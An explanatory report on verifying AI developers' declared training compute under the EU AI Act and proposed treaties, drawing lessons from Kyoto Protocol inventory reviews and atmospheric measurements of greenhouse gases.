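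Figures that look harmless on their own can also reveal a secret when combined. A reviewer who knows that a model took 10^26 FLOP to train and has 200 billion active parameters can divide the FLOP by six times the parameter count and conclude that it trained on about 83 trillion tokens. A developer might be willing to disclose either figure but not both.

Erben and colleagues want a second estimate based on the model's design. Checking it requires the number of parameters and training tokens, so reviewers could limit requests for it to cases where the hardware estimate is close to the threshold. Electricity use is another check on chip-hours, and it reveals little about the model. The AI Act already requires most providers to document known or estimated energy consumption.

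When reviewers do need sensitive records, they could read them on the developer's premises and take no copies, much as Kyoto reviewers read confidential data under supervision. They could also ask an engineer about an odd entry and get an answer the same day. The AI Office is already asking experts about "embedded" evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, and an evaluator working inside a company could perhaps read its training logs too. But a competitor may later hire a reviewer who still remembers what the records contained.

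Aggregated logs reveal less than detailed ones. They give a reviewer the average number of chips, the average utilisation and the running time of each phase, which is enough to repeat the developer's multiplication but reveals nothing about the architecture. The averages would not show whether the chips spent part of their time on another model, so the reviewer would still need detailed logs from a few days chosen after the run has ended.

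The most private option is a check that reveals only whether a model is above the limit. The developer and the regulator could agree on a program that adds up the log entries on a sealed computer and displays "above" or "below". Arms control researchers have built similar devices that confirm an object matches a nuclear warhead declaration without displaying the measurements. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could do the same for a sum of log entries, though someone would still have to verify that the entries were genuine.

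Such a check must use a fixed limit. If a reviewer could keep choosing new limits between 10^25 and 10^26, each answer could halve the remaining range on a logarithmic scale, and five answers would narrow the figure to a range about 7 per cent wide.

The method would also be difficult to combine with adjustments. Reviewers can't replace a doubtful utilisation figure with a conservative one if they can't see it, unless the program itself detects the gap and applies the default. The two sides would have to agree on which computation counts before they wrote the program. The method would suit a developer with complete records and a simple training run, but would help little in the cases most likely to end in a dispute.

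### What the AI Office can do now

Until August 2026, the Commission relied largely on companies' goodwill to examine their models. By May, OpenAI had offered it access to a new cybersecurity model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The European Commission can now demand access and fine a provider that refuses. Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August, allows it to ask for a model's source code and parameters, and for as much access as the provider's own employees have. But the Commission wrote these rules for evaluating models. An expert with the parameters can count them but still not know how many tokens the model trained on or how long the chips ran, so the power to request documents is more useful for checking a compute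 figure.

The AI Office used that power within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. On 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). There is no public sign that the AI Office has used its powers to challenge a compute figure.

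An early disagreement over compute might never become public. The European Commission describes informal technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The Kyoto Protocol similarly let governments correct an estimate before reviewers adjusted it, but its reviewers published a report at the end.

If there is initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market. A compute figure that is a few per cent too low would rarely meet those conditions.

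### Technical bodies in treaty proposals

Published proposals differ on whether an international body should inspect developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the oversight of companies to national regulators. The organization's staff would check whether a country's regulator applied the international standards properly. This requires fewer inspectors and keeps most training records in the developer's country, but a national regulator may be reluctant to find that its country's leading company has broken a limit.

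*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a more intrusive approach. It would use FLOP thresholds to limit training and set up a central technical body to track chips and verify their use. The proposal assumes that the parties do not trust one another, so it cannot leave the checking to each national government.

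Proposals like these generally focus more on detecting a breach than on correcting a disputed number. A treaty would need a procedure for both, because an honest developer can still disagree with a reviewer about utilisation.

### A path for disputes

The timetable below is illustrative and does not come from any law or proposal. It starts when a developer notifies the reviewers, two weeks before training begins.

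| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Check the declaration, send questions and a provisional figure | Reviewers | 2 weeks |
| Supply records or accept the figure | Developer | 1 week |
| Confirm or change the figure | Reviewers | 1 week |
| Settle the measurements | Technical panel | 3 weeks |
| Decide what counts and which duties apply | Legal panel | 3 weeks |

The ruling would come ten weeks after notification, on about day 56 of the run. Suppose the developer with 30,000 chips could not document its 40 per cent utilisation, and the reviewers assumed 60 per cent. By their estimate, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP on day 65 instead of day 98. Under either assumption, the dispute would end before the developer had to stop.

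The timetable gives the developer only one week to reply, but only a provisional figure is at stake, and the developer should already have the records behind its declaration. The EU gives providers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, and a treaty should do the same before imposing a penalty.

The technical panel would decide on facts such as chip-hours, utilisation and number format. If the rules could be read in more than one way, it could calculate a total for each reading, and the legal panel would choose between them without having to judge a utilisation log. For the invented model whose developer generated private synthetic data, the technical panel would report 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP with that data and 9.8 × 10^24 without it. Any appeal would concern the law or the fairness of the procedure, and new records would go back to the technical panel.

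The reviewers who made the original estimate should explain it to the technical panel and answer questions, but should not advise the panel or vote. In the Slovak case, by contrast, one of the two experts who advised the enforcement branch had helped make the disputed adjustments.

EU law separates these roles only partly. If a member of the scientific panel evaluates a model for the European Commission, the Commission must remove that person from any current panel task where the evaluation could compromise their independence. But when an alert leads the AI Office to act, three panel members advise on the measures, and the regulation does not exclude those who prepared the alert. The Commission also investigates providers and decides on fines itself, though a provider can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

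The EU has no separate procedure for disputing a compute figure. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, but in doing so it accepts the figure. If the provider insists that its total is 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission disagrees, the Commission can classify the model and open proceedings over the missing notification. The provider would then have to dispute the measurement while defending itself against a fine.

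In those proceedings, only the provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally see the Commission's whole file. The provider's own engineers get versions with other companies' secrets removed, such as a cloud supplier's records. So a large dispute would need independent experts on both sides. If the scientific panel's 60 members were spread evenly over its eight fields, seven or eight would specialise in measuring compute. Three could be working on the original review and three on the dispute, which would leave one or two for all other cases.

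Only one member of a technical panel would need to understand how large models are trained. The others could be experts in measurement or auditing, since much of the work is comparing logs with invoices and electricity records.

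## What can a review of declared figures not catch?

The dispute procedure above begins when a developer notifies the reviewers. If a developer trains a model and tells nobody, the reviewers have no figure to question. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared training as a separate problem from under-reporting. Tiers, defaults and conservativeness factors help only with under-reporting.

Kyoto's reviewers could sometimes infer a missing figure from those of neighbouring countries, as they did with Slovakia's fluorinated gases. Nearly every country has refrigerators, cattle and landfills, so a reviewer can predict roughly what a blank entry should contain. Large training runs are too rare to predict this way, and each depends on one company's decision. A country with 100,000 advanced chips and no declared run may be hiding one, or its companies may be using the chips to answer customers' questions.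 A reviewer could not tell which by comparing the country with its neighbours.

### Measuring the air

Inventories can also be checked against evidence that does not depend on what governments report. An atmospheric inversion uses measured concentrations of a gas to estimate the emissions that probably caused them. *Characterization of German SF6 Emissions*, by Meixner, Wagenhäuser and colleagues, applied this method to sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), which insulates high-voltage switches and warms the climate about 24,000 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The measurements came from 22 European sites between 2020 and 2023. For every hour, a computer model traced 20,000 virtual particles back from each site through the recorded weather for up to 30 days, to find which areas the air had crossed. A second program then calculated the map of emissions that best explained the measurements.

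Germany's inventory attributed 68 per cent of the country's SF6 emissions in 2022 to old soundproof windows, which release the gas when people dispose of them. Emissions from windows would be spread across the country, but about a third of the total came from one area in the south-west, or roughly 30 tonnes a year according to the German Environment Agency's *F-gases*. The national total was still about right, apparently because the inventory had overestimated emissions from windows and underestimated those from industry by similar amounts. A reviewer who compared only the totals would have missed both errors.

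Europe's only producer of SF6, a chemical plant owned by Solvay, is in that area. It reported emissions of 56 kilograms for 2023, according to *Treibhausgas-Leck im Südwesten*, a news agency report published by GEA. The estimate of 30 tonnes is more than 500 times that figure, but it covers the whole region, so it doesn't prove what the plant emitted. Solvay did not answer the agency's questions. In December 2025, it agreed with the state government to measure its emissions every week and have an outside institute measure them every month. The state's environment minister said that early figures showed a fall of 80 per cent.

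Kontext's *Treibhausgas-Skandal bei Solvay* reports that a Frankfurt researcher noticed the source in 2020 and told the ministry in 2023. The minister says she learned of the suspicion in April 2024, but the public did not hear about it until December 2025. In GEA's *Umweltministerin verteidigt Vorgehen zu Treibhausgas-Leck* (2026), she explains that the state might have owed damages if it had accused the company without proof, and that it had trouble finding an institute that could measure the gas on site.

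The gap is much larger for HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. Under the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries must destroy as much of it as they can and report the rest. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) puts global emissions in 2023 at 14,000 tonnes, about five times what countries had reported for 2021. The treaty's scientific advisers could not explain 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes of the 2023 emissions, according to an industry summary of the *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025). That is equivalent to about 170 to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than half of what Kazakhstan emits in a year.

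Scientists can estimate the world's HFC-23 emissions quite precisely, because the gas lasts for centuries and spreads throughout the atmosphere. Finding out who emitted it is harder and requires measuring stations downwind of the factories. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* links about 40 per cent of the emissions to eastern China. For much of the rest, scientists can tell from the measurements that some declared figures are wrong, but not which ones.

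### How reliable is the outside check?

Satellites can cover countries without measuring stations. The Salata Institute's research brief *Worldwide Inference of National Methane Emissions by Inversion of Satellite Observations* (2025) summarises a study of 161 countries by James East and colleagues. They estimated that human activities emitted 375 million tonnes of methane in 2023, 15 per cent more than countries had reported. For oil and gas, the gap was 32 per cent. In 44 countries, the estimate was more than 50 per cent above the official total, and in about as many others it was at least 23 per cent below.

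Not all of these differences are errors in the inventories. The estimate of 375 million tonnes has a range of 299 to 392 million, which includes the reported 326 million. It also includes 24 million tonnes from hydroelectric reservoirs, which most countries leave out of their reports. And an inversion starts from a first guess, here the countries' own reports, and stays close to it where there are few satellite observations. For example, East and colleagues had too few observations to correct Indonesia's low figure for coal mines.

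*Global greenhouse gas reconciliation 2022* (Deng, Ciais and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that inversion results are pulled strongly toward their starting estimates. Results can also differ by instrument. *Towards verifying and improving estimations of China's CO2 and CH4 budgets* reports that inversions based on ground stations give significantly lower methane emissions for China than those based on one satellite. The official figure agrees with the satellite-based estimates but looks too high compared with the ground-based ones.

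Governments do not have to compare their inventories with atmospheric estimates, but Deng and colleagues name Switzerland, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and Australia among the few that include such comparisons in their reports. Ireland now does so too. In the Irish Environmental Protection Agency's *Comparison of national emissions inventory with inverse estimates from atmospheric observations* (2026), the atmospheric estimates since 2020 are on average about 20 per cent below the inventory for methane and 12 per cent above it for nitrous oxide. For methane in 2024, the inventory figure is 19.1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and the atmospheric estimate is 17.1 million, give or take 4.5 million. The gap of 2 million tonnes is a reason to look at the method again, but a reviewer could not base an adjustment on it because it is smaller than the margin of error.

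### How far official figures have moved

The clearest correction concerns emissions that were overstated, whereas a country that cheated would understate them. By 2010, the UK's reported emissions of HFC-134a, a gas used mainly in car air conditioners, were almost twice the atmospheric estimate, according to *Re-Evaluation of the UK's HFC-134a Emissions Inventory Based on Atmospheric Observations* (2016). The difference was 3.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The researchers questioned several of the inventory model's assumptions about car air conditioners, and the University of Bristol's *Examination of HFC emissions in the UK leads to Government rethink* reports that the government reconsidered how it recorded the gas. Kyoto's reviewers would not have corrected the figure, because an adjustment could not lower emissions in a commitment year.

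Most revisions still come from people reading the methods. *UK greenhouse gas emissions statistics* (2026) lists this year's changes, which lower the estimate for 1990 by about 17 million tonnes and raise the one for 2023 by less than 1 million. The largest, a cut of 14.9 million tonnes in landfill emissions for 1990, followed an external review that found the old method inconsistent with the IPCC's guidelines. The note attributes none of the changes to atmospheric measurements. The revised inventory also includes emissions from industrial wastewater, which the UK had left out because the IPCC's 2006 guidelines gave no method for them. Reviewers applying those guidelines therefore had no grounds to object.

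Measurements of the air are useful for detecting errors in declared emissions, especially of long-lived industrial gases, but much less useful for correcting them. A government that leaves out a large source still has some reason to worry that these measurements will reveal it. An AI developer has no equivalent reason to worry, because computation releases nothing distinctive that a station in another country could sample.

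### Outside evidence on training

An inspector can still look at the chips, the electricity and the buildings. The table describes an invented data centre whose owner has declared no training run. The site has 70,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Each chip draws an assumed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the site needs about 100 megawatts. The last column gives the most computation the chips could have done at peak speed.

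| Evidence | What the inspector learns | Upper limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | The site can probably use 50 to 150 megawatts | 1.1 × 10^27 to 3.3 × 10^27 in a year |
| Chip sales and location records | It has 70,000 chips | 2.2 × 10^27 in a year |
| Electricity bills | It used 70 megawatts on average | 1.6 × 10^27 in a year |
| Cloud provider's records | One customer rented 30,000 chips for 120 days | 3.1 × 10^26 for that customer |

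Every limit is above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but none of them shows whether anybody trained a model, since the chips may have been used all year to run existing models. The limits are more useful for ruling out small sites. With fewer than about 6,500 of these chips, a site could not reach 10^26 FLOP in 180 days even at peak speed.

Satellite images are the least precise check because an inspector has to guess what a building contains from its size, cooling equipment and power lines. Infrared images can show whether the building gives off heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining images with inspections of suspicious sites, and checking data centres against their design plans, as nuclear inspectors do with nuclear plants. This could reveal a hidden room full of chips.

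Chip records are more precise, but they have to be nearly complete because a small gap can hide an entire violation. A country with a million chips might be able to account for 97 per cent of them. An emissions inventory compiler would be very happy with a 3 per cent error, because it leaves out only a small amount of gas. But the 30,000 missing chips, at 40 per cent utilisation, could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 98 days.

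Reporting rules can leave similar gaps. President Biden's revoked order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, as Erben and colleagues note. A cluster just below that limit could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The order also required reports on training runs, but a company that hid a run on such a cluster would not have had to report the cluster either.

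Cloud providers have better information, since they bill for the chips and monitor how well they work. A customer that rents tens of thousands of closely connected chips for several weeks is probably training a large model. Erben and colleagues point out that billing and monitoring records normally give only an upper limit on a run's compute, and that they are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments' help to get the records.

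Whistleblowers may be the only source who can say what the chips were doing, although they can't put a limit on any quantity. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. To hide a large run, a developer needs all the engineers who worked on it to keep quiet. That is a real obstacle for a company in a country with a free press, but a smaller one for a military laboratory.

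Newer technical proposals would record the work itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector record a digital fingerprint and timestamp for all data entering and leaving a data centre. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matches the recorded traffic, which would make it hard to run anything else there. But the paper treats undeclared compute elsewhere as "fully outside of the scope".

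The proposal in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) has the same limitation. Hardware fitted in data centres could confirm how much compute a run used, but the paper acknowledges that this cannot reveal what happens in data centres without the hardware. As a partial remedy, inspectors could check that every publicly available model matches a verified run. If a model had no matching run, somebody must have trained it in secret. This check would not catch a developer that did not release its model.

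### One run declared as several

A developer can also hide a large run by dividing it among cloud providers. If it uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP at each of four providers, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but every provider's records will be accurate and none will show a run above 10^26. Only someone who adds up the records will notice, and only if the customer used the same name each time. Erben and colleagues discuss "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, under which cloud providers would have to find out who really owns a large customer.

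A developer could split a large training run across many small sites. A site with 1,000 chips, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 180 days, performs about 6.2 × 10^24 operations, so 17 such sites would be enough for 10^26 operations. If slow connections between them reduced utilisation to 30 per cent, the developer would need 22. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be difficult to exempt data centres with hundreds or a few thousand chips, although exempting them would save inspectors a great deal of work. It discusses limiting the speed of connections between chips so that they can run models but not train large ones together. It finds the idea promising but lists numerous drawbacks.

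*Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that tracking chips from the factory onwards and relying on whistleblowers both still work when a run is spread over many sites. Inspections and satellite images become much less useful, because 1,000 chips need only about 1.4 megawatts and fit in an ordinary building.

A developer can also split training between companies on paper. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second adds 2.9 × 10^24, just under the one third of the original compute that would normally make it the provider under the EU's guidelines. The resulting model has used 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but the first company stayed below it and the second does not count as the provider. Both could report their figures truthfully. A reviewer would have to show that the two companies were really one developer, using evidence about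 ownership and contracts that utilisation logs don't contain.

### When the truth comes out too late

Hidden emissions usually have to continue for years to be worth hiding. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a source in any one year, they have a 67 per cent chance of noticing it during a five-year commitment period. A training run happens once and lasts a few months, so at the same rate inspectors would most likely miss it. They might get another chance later, because a model has to be run to be useful, but running it may need far fewer chips at any one time.

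Discovering a violation late is also less useful for AI compute than for emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emission budget had to make up the excess in the next period, with 30 per cent added. The extra gas warmed the planet in the meantime, but later cuts could largely compensate for it. A developer cannot make up for training a prohibited model by training a smaller one the next year. It can delete the model, but inspectors could hardly prove that no copy was left, because a model with 200 billion parameters takes up about 400 gigabytes and fits on a single portable drive.

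How much late discovery matters depends on the rule. The EU's duties are mostly about testing, security and reporting, so a provider that starts on them six months late still provides most of the benefit, unless something went wrong in those months. But if a treaty prohibits training above a limit because the resulting model might itself be dangerous, discovering a violation after the training run is close to failure. A delay like the five years between the first suspicion about the German SF6 source and public knowledge of it would be far too long.

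### What a false declaration still has to match

Reviews of declared figures are still useful because many errors are honest mistakes. An ordinary review of methods corrected one such mistake in the UK's landfill estimate 36 years after the emissions, when it was too late to measure the air above the landfills. A developer that confuses two number formats or forgets to count its reinforcement learning makes the same kind of mistake, and a reviewer can find it without outside evidence.

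Review also makes lying more complicated. Suppose a developer used 40,000 chips for 90 days but declares only 20,000. Its power use will be about 28 megawatts higher than the declared chips would need, its cloud invoices will be twice what 20,000 chips would cost, and its number of training tokens will not match the declared compute. The developer can falsify its own records, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing several estimates cannot detect fraud if they all rely on information from the developer. But it can't easily falsify the records of its electricity supplier and cloud provider as well. It would have to claim that it used the other 20,000 chips for something else, and a reviewer could ask it to explain that use.

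Reviewers can limit how much computation an owner could hide by continuing to ask for records of the work done. At 40 per cent utilisation, the data centre with 70,000 chips performs about 8.7 × 10^26 operations a year. If its owner can document 90 per cent of that work, the remaining 8.7 × 10^25 operations are too few for a run above 10^26. At 60 per cent utilisation, the remaining tenth would be enough for such a run, and the owner would have to document more than 92 per cent of the work to rule one out. Inventory compilers make a similar check when they compare the fuel supplied to a country with the fuel its industries say they burned.

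A company or state could still cheat by declaring nothing and using secret chips. This is expensive and risky for a company, which has to deceive its suppliers, its auditors and most of its staff. It is much easier for a state that owns the data centres, power stations and records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that such a state could also disguise training as the ordinary use of a model.
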